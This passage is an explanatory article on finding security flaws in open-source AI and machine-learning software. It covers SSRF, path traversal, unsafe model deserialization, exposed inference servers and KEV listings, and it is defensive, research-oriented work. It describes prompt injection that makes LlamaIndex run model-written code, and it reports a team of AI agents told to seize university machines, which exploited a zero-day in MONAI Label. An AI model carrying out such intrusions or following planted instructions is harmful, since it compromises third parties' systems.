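# Hunting for vulnerabilities in open-source AI and machine-learning tools

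## What does hunting for vulnerabilities in AI tools involve?

Vulnerability research on AI tools is the search for security flaws in the software that people use to build and run machine-learning models. A model is mostly a large file of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model gives useful answers. Other software loads the data, spreads the training over many machines, records each attempt and answers users' requests. Much of this software is open source, which means anyone can read, use and change its code. Security researchers have been checking that code for mistakes since about 2023 and have found hundreds, some of which would let a stranger copy private files or run commands on the machine that holds the model.

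### Two meanings of "threat hunting"

People in the AI field often call this work threat hunting or threat research. This causes some confusion, because network defenders already used "threat hunting" for a different job. In the strict sense, a threat hunter looks for intruders. *TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, defines hunting as "the proactive detection and investigation of malicious activity within a network". The hunter starts by guessing what an intruder would have to do, collects records from the organisation's own machines (such as which program started another, or which addresses a machine contacted), and investigates whatever looks wrong. Most traces of an intrusion are fleeting, so somebody has to record them as they occur.

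A vulnerability researcher downloads a program's source code and looks for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has done so yet. The code remains available, and reading it requires no access to anyone's network.

People in AI mostly use the term for this second activity. *AI Threat Research*, a podcast episode from Protect AI, a company that sells AI security, gives Dan McInerney's title as "Lead AI Threat Researcher". McInerney describes his job as checking reports submitted to huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and looking for new flaws in the time left over. Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr* gives him much the same title and describes him as the developer of a program that traces user input through source code.

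LMDeploy is an open-source toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory for running language models, including models that take pictures as input. When a user sent it the web address of a picture, it fetched the picture without checking whether the address pointed to a private part of the network, according to SC Media's *LMDeploy vulnerability exploited, highlighting AI infrastructure risks*. Within 13 hours of the flaw becoming public in April 2026, the security company Sysdig saw attackers using it to probe internal networks and target the metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine can obtain its own credentials. Updating to version 0.12.3 or later fixes the flaw, according to BeyondMachines' *LMDeploy AI Inference Engine Exploited Hours After SSRF Disclosure*.

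A threat hunter can use the details of such a flaw to work out what traces an attack would leave. A program that runs a model seldom has a good reason to contact the metadata service, so the security firm Rescana advises defenders to log and flag those connections. Protect AI's *Threat Research* describes how the company Oligo Security uncovered a live hacking campaign that used flaws first reported through huntr to attack Ray, a tool for spreading work over many machines. The basic precaution for Ray is to let only trusted machines reach its network ports.

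### The software around one model

Suppose a furniture shop wants a model that answers questions about customers' photographs of damaged goods. The model will pass through half a dozen kinds of software before it reaches the customer. At each step, a security researcher wants to know who can send data to the program. Most of the flaws in this field occur at trust boundaries, where data from a less trusted party reaches more trusted code, as when a customer's photograph arrives at the shop's server. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies 529 published vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects and sorts the tools into a data layer, a model layer and an application layer.

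The shop first uses a pipeline tool such as Mage AI to gather old photographs and customer conversations, clean them and pass them on. It may also add a public dataset with Hugging Face's Datasets library. Employees with a login can send data to these tools, but so can any customer who has uploaded a picture and whoever published the dataset.

In the next step, training, the shop's engineers write their code with PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and use Ray to run it on a cluster, a group of machines working as one. Engineers submit jobs to the cluster, and its machines exchange instructions and partial results. If the software accepts instructions from anything that can reach the right port, the trust boundary is the edge of the network, and an attacker who compromises one laptop inside it can send instructions to the cluster.

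Building a model usually takes many training runs, so the team keeps an experiment tracker, such as MLflow or TensorBoard, to record the settings and results of each run. MLflow also stores the finished models. Training jobs write to the tracker automatically, and the team uses it through a web page. If the network is carelessly configured, anyone who finds the page can use it too.

Training produces a saved model file, perhaps in PyTorch's own format or in GGUF, the format of the llama.cpp project. The shop probably started with a downloaded model that somebody else had trained. Whoever made that file chose the data that every program opening it will read. With some formats, opening the file can also run code that its maker put there.

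An inference server such as vLLM or Ollama then loads the file and answers requests over the network. The shop plans for only its own website to send requests to the server, but such plans often fail. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI services open to the internet, only 2% of which were behind an HTTP login.

The top layer is the application that customers see. The shop might build it with LangChain, a framework for connecting models to other software, or put a ready-made chat page such as Open WebUI in front of the model. Every customer can send data to this layer, and so can the author of any document the application looks up while preparing an answer. The model's output is another source of data. A customer has partly steered that output, and the application may pass it straight to a database or a web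 page.

### What can go wrong

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its security rules forbid. These rules can be unwritten. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, refers to an "explicit or implicit security policy". Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in lunary, a tool for monitoring language-model applications, that let a user from one organisation edit or delete another organisation's prompts. This is a vulnerability even if no manual forbids it. The server can prevent it by checking, on every request, that the data belongs to the person asking. A bug that doesn't affect security, such as a chart with the wrong labels, is not a vulnerability.

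The worst outcome is usually remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Quite different mistakes can lead to RCE. Many language models come with a chat template, a small text file that sets out how to format a conversation for the model. LiteLLM, a gateway that gives applications one interface to many models, once processed unchecked templates with an engine that can also execute code. A malicious template in a downloaded model's configuration could therefore run commands on the server. Wang and colleagues recommend using only trusted templates or processing them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where code can do little damage.

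Path traversal was the most common class in the collection, with 121 of the 529 vulnerabilities. In this kind of attack, a crafted file name makes a program read or write outside its intended folder. Models are often distributed as archives, which pack several named files into one. If a file's name includes steps up and out of the folder, a program that unpacks the archive without checking the name will write the file outside the folder, perhaps over one that the system needs. A program can prevent this by working out each file's full destination before writing and rejecting any outside the folder.

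The LMDeploy flaw was a case of server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests to addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly. A firewall that keeps the attacker out still lets requests from the shop's own server through. MITRE's *CWE-918* recommends a list of permitted destinations when the developers know them in advance. For a service that cannot easily have such a list because it accepts links to pictures from anywhere on the web, it suggests blocking private addresses instead, but warns that attackers can often get around the block. In one framework for language-model applications that MITRE mentions, a reply from an outside site could redirect the server to a local address, so the check has to cover redirects as well as the address that the user typed.

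Deserialization rebuilds program objects from stored or transmitted bytes, and a program does it whenever it loads a saved model. It is dangerous when the bytes come from an untrusted source and the format can carry instructions as well as data, as Python's pickle format can. MITRE's *CWE-502* lists a model-management platform where a crafted object inside a model file led to code execution. MITRE's remedies include a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has altered the file since its maker signed it, and a list of permitted object types. The signature helps only if the signer is trustworthy. MITRE cautions that the list alone is not enough, because people keep finding new ways to misuse types that looked harmless.

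### How a flaw gets a name, a number and a date

A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, which lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The LMDeploy flaw is CVE-2026-33626. The CVE Program's *Terminology* calls the bare word "CVE" ambiguous and prefers "CVE ID", but hardly anyone in the field follows this. Approved organisations, including software companies, open-source projects and bounty platforms, assign the identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), two flaws that developers can fix independently should get two identifiers, while several products that share the same faulty code share one. A count of CVEs is therefore a rough measure of how much is wrong with a piece of software. The rules also forbid these organisations from deciding a case solely on the basis that the product is AI.

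A CWE is a catalogue number for a class of weakness. CVE-2026-33626 identifies a single mistake in LMDeploy, while CWE-918 identifies SSRF in general. Path traversal is CWE-22 and unsafe deserialization is CWE-502. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, marks SSRF and unsafe deserialization as "often prevalent" in AI software.

The CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10. The security company Sophos lists inputs that include whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to do something first, and how far the attack damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. LMDeploy's flaw scored 7.5, which the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classes as "high", although SC Media called it critical. The NVD's "high" band runs from 7.0 to 8.9, and "critical" starts at 9.0. None of the inputs Sophos lists measures how many people run the software, but having few users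 seems to be poor protection anyway. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a statement from Sysdig, which had repeatedly seen attackers exploit critical flaws in AI infrastructure within hours of publication over six months, "regardless of the size or extent of their install base".

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and it becomes public after a fix or an agreed deadline. For example, a researcher who finds a path traversal in an experiment tracker would write to its maintainers, agree on a date with them and keep quiet until then. An older name for this is "responsible disclosure", which CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* avoids because vendors call researchers irresponsible for publishing before there is a patch, and researchers call vendors irresponsible for taking too long to write one.

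Even well-coordinated publication of a vulnerability helps attackers somewhat. The LMDeploy advisory named the affected file and parameter, explained the cause and included a sample of the faulty code. In Sysdig's view, this made it practically a ready-made prompt for getting a commercial language model to write an attack. Defenders use the same details to work out whether they are affected and what to look for in their logs. But 13 hours gives them little time, and an organization that installs updates once a month would have been too late.

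### Flaws in the software and attacks on the model

Vulnerability research on AI tools deals with flaws in the code around a model, like those described so far, and the response is a patch. A large and better-known body of research deals with fooling the model itself. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to get it wrong, such as a photograph of a broken table, altered in ways no person would notice, that the shop's model classifies as undamaged. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model gives answers its makers trained it to refuse. Either can succeed even when all the surrounding code is correct, and the usual response is to retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs.

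Wang and colleagues think the code has had less attention than the models, although much of the practical danger lies there. Of their 529 vulnerabilities, 81.5% were of kinds that occur in any software. McInerney made the same point more bluntly in the Protect AI episode, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out, saying "you're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM". A colleague, Marcello Salvati, added an exception for people who had really messed up somewhere. McInerney expected the attack to come through the web interface around the model, where a tester with ordinary web-hacking skills could find the hole.

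In 24 of the 529 cases, the attacker went through the model by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the text that the model reads. For example, LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to a company's data, had a feature that asked a model to write Python code and then ran that code without checking it. Someone who could influence the prompt could get the model to write a harmful command, which the library would then run. Prompt injection targets the model's behaviour, and a better-trained model might follow such instructions less often, but the vulnerability is in the library. The fix is to check the generated code and confine it to a sandbox.

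## Why has AI and ML software become a target?

Most flaws in AI tools are kinds found in any software, so the flaws alone do not explain why attackers would look for them here. People in the field usually give some mixture of five explanations, some better supported than others: the machines running these tools hold valuable things, many of the tools have no login, research code went into production quickly, some features are designed to run a user's code, and projects copy code from each other.

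### What the machines hold

The server that runs the furniture shop's model probably has a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does the arithmetic for neural networks and is expensive to buy or rent. The server may also store keys to the shop's cloud account, customers' photographs and the trained model.

Attackers steal computing time. The Hacker News (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Pillar Security reported under the name Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The attackers scan the internet for Ollama, vLLM and similar servers that answer without a login, check how good the answers are, and then sell access at a discount while the owner pays the bill. Cloud credentials are another common target. *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 attackers were stealing them from the metadata service through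 an SSRF flaw in MLflow, which version 3.15.0 fixes.

There is less evidence of attackers going after models and training data. Social media posts collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page about a flaw in the visual application builder Langflow, describe a ransomware operation called JADEPUFFER that used the flaw to get in and encrypt saved models and training sets. Langflow fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0. Wang and colleagues estimated what an attacker could reach through known flaws in live services, and found model files at risk more often than GPUs. But an attacker can sell computing time or a cloud key right away, and would probably have more trouble finding a buyer for a model built for someone else's narrow task.

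### Software written for a trusted network

Many AI tools have no login because their developers expected people to run them on a laptop or behind a firewall. Ollama ships without authentication, and its maintainers have made clear they don't plan to add any, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). This is fairly harmless on a laptop that accepts no outside connections, but it becomes risky when someone installs Ollama on a rented server and opens it to the internet so that a colleague can use it. The owner can avoid this exposure by keeping the server on a private network or putting a password-protected proxy in front of it.

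The share of servers that require no login varies widely between AI tools. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* gives counts from Intruder, a company that looks for weaknesses in its customers' systems. Of more than 5,200 Ollama servers on the internet, 1,652 required no authentication, just under a third. For Open WebUI, a chat interface, it was 24 of more than 12,000. Flowise and Langflow, both visual tools for building AI applications, fell in between, with 92 of more than 2,650 and 25 of more than 300. Default settings probably explain much of the difference.

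Keeping AI software on a private network may not be enough to protect it. GajShield describes a flaw in Ray that let a malicious website or advertisement use a developer's browser to reach a copy of Ray running inside the company. Ray 2.52.0 fixes the flaw.

One plausible but hard-to-test explanation is that AI software is built and adopted in haste. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026) argue in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a study from the security company VulnCheck, that many AI products are so new that their developers overlook basic security, and that new users skip the safety instructions. They knew of one exploited flaw in Langflow before 2026 and of twelve by August. The increase fits their argument, but it could also have happened because Langflow became more popular and attracted more attackers.

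The case is stronger for features that run code by design. In most web programs, an attacker who wants to run commands has to trick the program into doing something it wasn't meant to do. A workflow builder or a notebook already runs code for its users, so the attacker only has to reach that feature. The security company Expel traced six Langflow flaws with evidence of exploitation to endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) that ran code or workflows without properly checking the requester's identity or permissions. Expel recommends checking the user's identity at every such endpoint and confirming that the user owns the workflow. Langflow 1.10.1 includes fixes for all six flaws.

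Copied code mostly helps people searching for vulnerabilities, since a mistake in one inference server may also exist in others that borrowed from it. Mistakes also recur within a single project. According to a post on Intruder's page, two Langflow flaws involved different endpoints passing user input to the same dangerous function.

### How much of it is on the open internet

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed count of publicly reachable AI services. They started with 233 remotely exploitable flaws in 21 projects and worked out a fingerprint for each project, such as its web page title or icon. FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, returned 353,211 matches, of which 63,243 responded when the researchers contacted them. The researchers then identified the version each service was running, usually by querying it, and checked it against the affected versions listed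 in security advisories. By this test, 28,870 services, or 45.6%, had at least one known flaw.

Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify (a platform for building language-model applications) accounted for 91.6% of the affected services. The rates differed widely, as these figures from Wang and colleagues show. RAGFlow looks up documents for a model to use in its answers, and Gradio provides a simple web page for using a model.

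| Project | Services that answered | With a known flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dify | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| Open WebUI | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Ollama | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Gradio | 5,150 | 454 | 9% |
| RAGFlow | 1,535 | 1,288 | 84% |
| TensorBoard | 317 | 0 | 0% |

A version number is decent evidence that the faulty code is on the machine, but it doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit it. The owner may have switched off the affected feature, put the whole server behind a login, or applied the fix by hand without changing the version number. Some flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may produce both false positives and false negatives. It would also miss a fully updated Ollama server with no login, which anyone can use.

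The Mysterium VPN scan that Paganini reported in September 2026 checked for logins instead of versions. Mysterium sells private internet connections, so it stands to gain when people worry about exposure. Only 2% of the 36,769 services had an HTTP authentication gate, but the other 98% weren't necessarily open to everybody. Many web programs show their login page to anyone and ask for the password there, which a test for an HTTP-level gate could easily miss. Marr's figures for Open WebUI suggest that this limitation matters a good deal.

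Counts of Ollama servers differ by a factor of about twenty. Wang and colleagues got responses from 8,103, LeakIX found 12,269 with no authentication, and research by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, reported by The Hacker News in January 2026, found 175,000. Part of the gap probably comes from servers going online and offline. FOFA had 100,706 matches for Ollama, but fewer than one in twelve responded.

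### What decoy servers record

To find out whether attackers target exposed servers, researchers set up honeypots, decoy servers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. Anyone who sends a honeypot a request is therefore either scanning the internet or trying to break in, and the honeypot records what they send. Some honeypots only imitate a program, while others run the real, vulnerable software in isolation, so the attack succeeds and researchers can watch what the intruder does next.

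VulnCheck's Langflow decoys are the real kind. Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attempts on them through three flaws, and followed two intruders closely. One decoy went online on May 12, 2026, and an attacker had control of it by May 20. Ten days later the attacker ran a program that collected credentials for about 20 seconds and sent them to another machine. The other intruder first got into a second decoy on April 22 but didn't start mining cryptocurrency there until the end of May. In June the intruder disabled the system's audit log and began using the machine to look for more victims.

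Other decoys have also detected scans and attacks aimed at AI tools. The security company watchTowr saw people scanning for MLflow within hours after the SSRF flaw received its CVE on August 17, according to Paganini. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoys in the UK had recorded over 360 attempts to exploit another Langflow flaw, which affects versions up to 1.4.2. The attackers were looking for secret keys, remote logins and environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords.

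It is easy to read too much into these totals. One person with a script can make thousands of attempts, so a handful of people might have made all 15,000. A decoy also attracts people who attack whatever they find, while an intruder who has already picked a victim has no reason to visit it.

### AI tools in the KEV catalog

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. US civilian agencies must deal with each one by a deadline. For a LiteLLM flaw added in June 2026, they had 14 days to install version 1.83.7 or take other approved precautions, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV* (2026).

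By late November 2026 the catalog had at least twelve entries for six AI and machine-learning tools.

| Tool | Use | Entries | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Building AI workflows | 6 | May 2025; March, May, July (two) and August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Gateway to many models | 2 | June and September 2026 |
| Marimo | Python notebook | 1 | April 2026 |
| Ray | Spreading work over a cluster | 1 | August 2026 |
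| MLflow | Experiment tracker | 1 | August 2026 |
| MONAI Label | Labelling medical images | 1 | November 2026 |

The Langflow dates come from Reiter and colleagues, whose list stops in August, so the true number may be higher. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports the second LiteLLM entry, the NVD records Marimo's, and Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*, covers Ray's. Which tools to count is a judgment call. This count leaves out n8n and Kestra, which automate all kinds of workflows, and Starlette, a general web framework that many AI servers use. It also leaves out GPUStack, which manages clusters of GPUs. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* lists GPUStack, but the tracker mixes CISA's entries with some flaws from other sources.

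The KEV catalog had 1,807 entries by November 30, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage*. Only twelve are for AI tools, but eleven of those were added in 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions that year up to November 27, so AI tools made up about 3.4% of them.

The catalog undercounts exploited flaws, though nobody knows by how much. CISA lists only half of the twelve Langflow flaws that VulnCheck considers exploited. Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, which dominated Wang and colleagues' scan, are all missing from 0dayNews' list of vendors. In Ollama's case, part of the reason may be that CISA lists only vulnerabilities, and attackers don't need one to steal computing time from a server with no login.

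### Would any young web software look like this?

A sceptic could accept these numbers and still doubt that AI has much to do with them. Any new, popular web software that is easy to install might have weak defaults, ordinary bugs and careless owners, and attackers would eventually find it.

Quite a lot of evidence fits this view. In September 2026 GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet-wide scanning, noticed thousands of attempts to exploit two Langflow flaws "inside ordinary commodity crawling", according to a post on Intruder's page. In another post there, the operator of a decoy describes a single address trying both a Langflow flaw and one in PHP, a web programming language much older than the current AI tools.

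The MONAI Label attack supports the same conclusion. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), the attacker gave a team of AI agents a list of addresses belonging to East Asian universities and told them to get control of the machines. One machine was running MONAI Label. The agents found a zero-day path traversal flaw in it, one the maintainers did not yet know about, and exploited it in about 11 minutes. The attacker had picked the universities rather than the AI software. Allowing only trusted machines to connect to such a server would keep out strangers working through a list of addresses.

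The whole KEV catalog is also growing. KBY Technologies found 45% more additions in 2026 than in the same part of 2025, spread over 123 vendors instead of 92. The increase is still about 40% when the known AI entries are excluded from both years. Expel found evidence of exploitation for only 4.2% of the more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs it follows, even though it counts published demonstrations and forecasts as evidence. That share is lower than the headlines suggest, but without the same calculation for other software, it doesn't show whether AI tools are unusual.

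Marr thinks they are, and says the AI systems that Intruder examined are more vulnerable, exposed and misconfigured on average than any other software the company has investigated. This is the right kind of comparison, but the result depends on what Intruder had investigated before. A fairer test would run the same scans on AI tools and other self-hosted web software of the same age and popularity. Wang and colleagues had no such comparison group.

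The sceptic is probably right about how attackers get in, but what they do once inside shows that some want things an ordinary web server doesn't have. Any fast machine would have suited the cryptocurrency miner on VulnCheck's decoy. But the sellers in Operation Bizarre Bazaar test the quality of a model's answers before putting a price on it, so a hacked blog would be no use to them. Another intruder on a VulnCheck decoy went for the AI provider keys that Langflow stores, according to a post on Intruder's page.

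## Which tools have been examined, and what kinds of flaws were found?

Web interfaces and monitoring tools account for 63% of the 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues collected. The researchers selected 567 popular, active GitHub projects that support language models, then searched public databases, huntr's reports and the publications of four security companies for flaws in those projects. They excluded anything older than ChatGPT. Two researchers labelled the flaws independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Agreement between the first two, corrected for chance, was 0.65 on a first batch, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 after they tightened the definitions.

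Only 77 of the 567 projects had a flaw in the final collection.

| Kind of tool | Projects with flaws | Flaws | Flaws per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and front ends | 21 | 210 | 10.0 |
| Logging and LLMOps (monitoring models in use) | 11 | 124 | 11.3 |
| Training frameworks | 9 | 67 | 7.4 |
| Agent frameworks (letting a model take actions) | 12 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Model serving | 9 | 21 | 2.3 |
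| Retrieval frameworks (finding documents for a model) | 2 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Gateways | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Data pipelines | 4 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Vector databases (searching text by meaning) | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Model inference | 1 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Quantization (shrinking a model to save memory) | 1 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Plugins and tool calling | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |

The last column may make the software look worse than it is, because it leaves out the 490 projects with no recorded flaw. Across all 567 projects, the average falls from 6.9 flaws per project to just under one. Some of the 490 may be well written, but others have probably never had a serious review.

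Injection was the second most common cause, after path traversal. It happens when a program treats data as part of a command, a database query or a web page. The usual fix is to pass the data separately from the instructions, or to neutralise characters that have a special meaning. The third most common cause was improper access control, where a program doesn't properly check what a user is allowed to do.

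| Cause | Flaws | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 121 | 22.9% | Traditional |
| Injection | 91 | 17.2% | Traditional |
| Improper access control | 76 | 14.4% | Traditional |
| Unsafe handling of model files, templates and datasets | 54 | 10.2% | LLM-specific |
| Outsiders choosing an address or resource (including SSRF) | 43 | 8.1% | Traditional |
| Memory and calculation errors | 32 | 6.1% | Traditional |
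| Trusting a model's output | 24 | 4.5% | LLM-specific |
| Using up memory or processing time | 23 | 4.4% | Traditional |
| Weak controls in LLMOps workflows | 16 | 3.0% | LLM-specific |
| Insecure messages between training machines | 4 | 0.8% | LLM-specific |
| Other | 45 | 8.5% | Traditional |

The ranking is different in a more recent sample. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories listed 99 different CWE numbers. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Path traversal came sixth, with 18.

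It's hard to say whether the flaws themselves changed between the two samples. Wang and colleagues drew most of their sample from a bounty platform, while Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisories for words such as "llama" and "openai". That search also brought in 35 advisories about packages with little or no connection to language models. Some software also received more scrutiny in one period than in the other.

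### Does AI software have flaws of its own kind?

Wang and colleagues call 98 of the flaws they studied, or 18.5%, specific to language models, while Shifat and colleagues report "no evidence of new implementation-level weakness classes". These findings need not conflict, because the two groups meant different things by a specific flaw. Wang's group looked at where the attacker's data came in and what it put at risk, while Shifat's group looked at what mistake the programmer had made.

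The largest group among the 98 flaws is unsafe deserialization while loading a model, with 28 cases. These count as LLM-specific because a model file is an entry point that ordinary software doesn't have. But the underlying mistake, CWE-502, long predates language models, and the precautions against it are the same as in other software.

Wang and colleagues classified three path traversal flaws as LLM-specific, because the attack came through a model file, and 121 as traditional. A model archive and an ordinary zip file can exploit the same missing check. The lunary flaw that let one organisation edit another's prompts also counts as LLM-specific because the unprotected records were prompts, even though the missing check was an ordinary one.

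*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,888 flaws in 230 components on huntr's list of targets to find those where the model itself has to do something for the attack to work. Five researchers traced each attack from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation and found 41 such flaws. A malicious model file doesn't count, because the damage is done before the model has answered anything. The nearest equivalent in Wang's collection is the 24 flaws that come from trusting a model's output. Under this narrower definition, the LLM-specific share of that collection falls from 18.5% to 4.5%.

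The 41 flaws are 1.4% of everything Ma and colleagues examined, but 35% of the 116 they considered related to language models. Their standard for "related" must have been strict, since Wang's group found 529 flaws in a third as many projects. Neither percentage deserves much weight. Ma's group also looked at an earlier collection of 1,229 library flaws, and only 11 needed the model.

Even these flaws mostly fit existing CWE classes. In 20 of the 41, the program ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had written, which is a form of code injection. In seven more, it ran a database query from the model. Just over half of the 41 were rated critical, a larger share than in any comparison group. This is probably largely because flaws that let an attacker run code tend to score high on the CVSS scale, however the code arrives.

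AI software has some entry points that other software lacks, but its coding mistakes are almost all familiar ones. Security reviewers can therefore use the methods they already know, as long as they treat downloaded models, chat templates and the model's replies as untrusted data.

The CWE number doesn't record any of this. Shifat and colleagues therefore labelled 100 of their advisories a second time, using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Supply-chain risk, which covers problems in the models, tools and libraries an application depends on, applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, where a model has more power to act than is safe, applied to 20, and prompt injection applied to 18, with ten advisories having both of these labels. In a typical case, planted text changes what the model passes to a tool, and the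 tool puts it unchecked into a system command. The CWE label is command injection, and the tool's developer can fix the flaw by validating the input and keeping it separate from the command. But GitHub's advisories have no field showing whether a model was involved, so the researchers had to sort the 133 affected packages by hand.

### Flaws in borrowed code

AI projects also inherit flaws from the libraries they use. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, listed the packages imported by 52 open-source language-model projects and found 890 known vulnerabilities in them. The most common type, with 262 cases, was denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program crash or stop responding.

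The yearly count of flaws peaked at 239 in 2021, and 200 of those were in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Over the whole period, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 71% of the flaws. Django is a general web framework and Ansible sets up servers, so many of the flaws counted as AI risks are in software that isn't specific to AI.

Of the 33 projects that listed the library versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. Upgrading usually fixes the problem. But Liu and colleagues did not check whether the projects used the faulty part of each library, and a project can import a large library for a single harmless function.

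Other studies have mapped many more dependencies. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 1,229 library flaws mentioned above, traced 8,862 libraries behind 3,859 applications on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculated how far a flaw can spread through 13,486 packages. On average, a flaw reached about eight packages directly and 142 at the next step.

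Software can also depend on models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that 3,757 of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged as unsafe by a security scanner were named in open-source code. These are unsafe files rather than flaws in tools, so they should be counted separately.

### Why the counts follow attention

Yearly counts of disclosures mostly reflect when people were looking for flaws, so the peak in 2021 doesn't mean that TensorFlow's programmers introduced more flaws that year. Half the flaws in Liu and colleagues' collection had been in the code for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them, and a single TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws.

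The same seems to be happening across software in general. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, as AI agents joined the search. Reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code became several times more frequent, even though that code had not suddenly become worse.

When a project is new, it is harder to tell whether a large number of reported flaws reflects poor code or close attention from researchers. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, quickly became hugely popular. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying such agents, public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories for it within five months, including nine new entries in four days in March 2026. OpenClaw's popularity attracted researchers, but software that grows this fast may also contain many flaws.

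Bounties also influence where people look for flaws. Of the 529 flaws in Wang's collection, 348 came from huntr. This probably overstates the platform's role a little. Wang and colleagues removed hundreds of duplicates from the other sources and none from huntr, so they seem to have credited huntr with flaws that other sources also listed. Still, people who hunt for money have good reason to choose projects that pay, and flaws that are quick to find and easy to demonstrate. A path traversal in a web interface is often both. The study of 2,888 flaws took its components from huntr's list, so it could not include a tool that huntr didn't cover.

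Repeating the same mistake can also quickly increase the number of flaws. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, point to more than 17 similar SQL injection flaws in LlamaIndex's modules for different databases. SQL is a language for querying databases. The usual fix for injection applies to these flaws.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examined security issues that developers of AI projects had reported. The most frequent problem was incompatibility between dependencies, which few bounty hunters would report.

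None of these studies measured how many hours people had spent examining each tool, so a project with 30 published flaws may be less secure than one with three, or it may just have been examined more thoroughly.

### Tools that few people seem to have examined

One rough way to find neglected tools is to compare each kind's share of packages with its share of known flaws. Hu and colleagues classed 23.5% of their packages as gateways, but gateways had only 1.9% of the flaws in Wang's collection, all in one project. Plugins and external tools made up 4.8% of packages and 0.8% of flaws, vector databases 5.0% and 1.5%, and data pipelines 4.8% and 1.7%. Front ends had a larger share of flaws (39.7%) than of packages (13.2%).

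The comparison is crude, since the two samples differ and many packages are tiny and have few users. But a low count is not very reassuring, since the KEV catalog now lists two flaws in the gateway LiteLLM.

Model serving also had few published flaws in Wang's collection, with 21 in nine projects. However, in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled bug reports from five programs that run language models, including vLLM and llama.cpp, and confirmed 929 real bugs. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, but a crash that any user can trigger from outside may well be one. Researchers have since paid more attention to these programs. Across four projects, Dong and colleagues counted 16 disclosed flaws that let a user exhaust a model server's resources. Operators can reduce this risk by limiting the size and number of requests.

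The widest gap in coverage may be in software for building agents. Dong and colleagues collected 688 repositories of reusable AI software, 373 of them mainly for coordinating agents. The 251 public vulnerabilities they gathered came from only 18 projects. Many of the others are very new, and 148 of the repositories appeared in the first three months of 2026. The researchers used known flaws as patterns to search 20 repositories, and then OpenClaw, and found more than 20 zero-day flaws, 11 of which maintainers have acknowledged so far.

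## How do flaws arise in the servers that run models?

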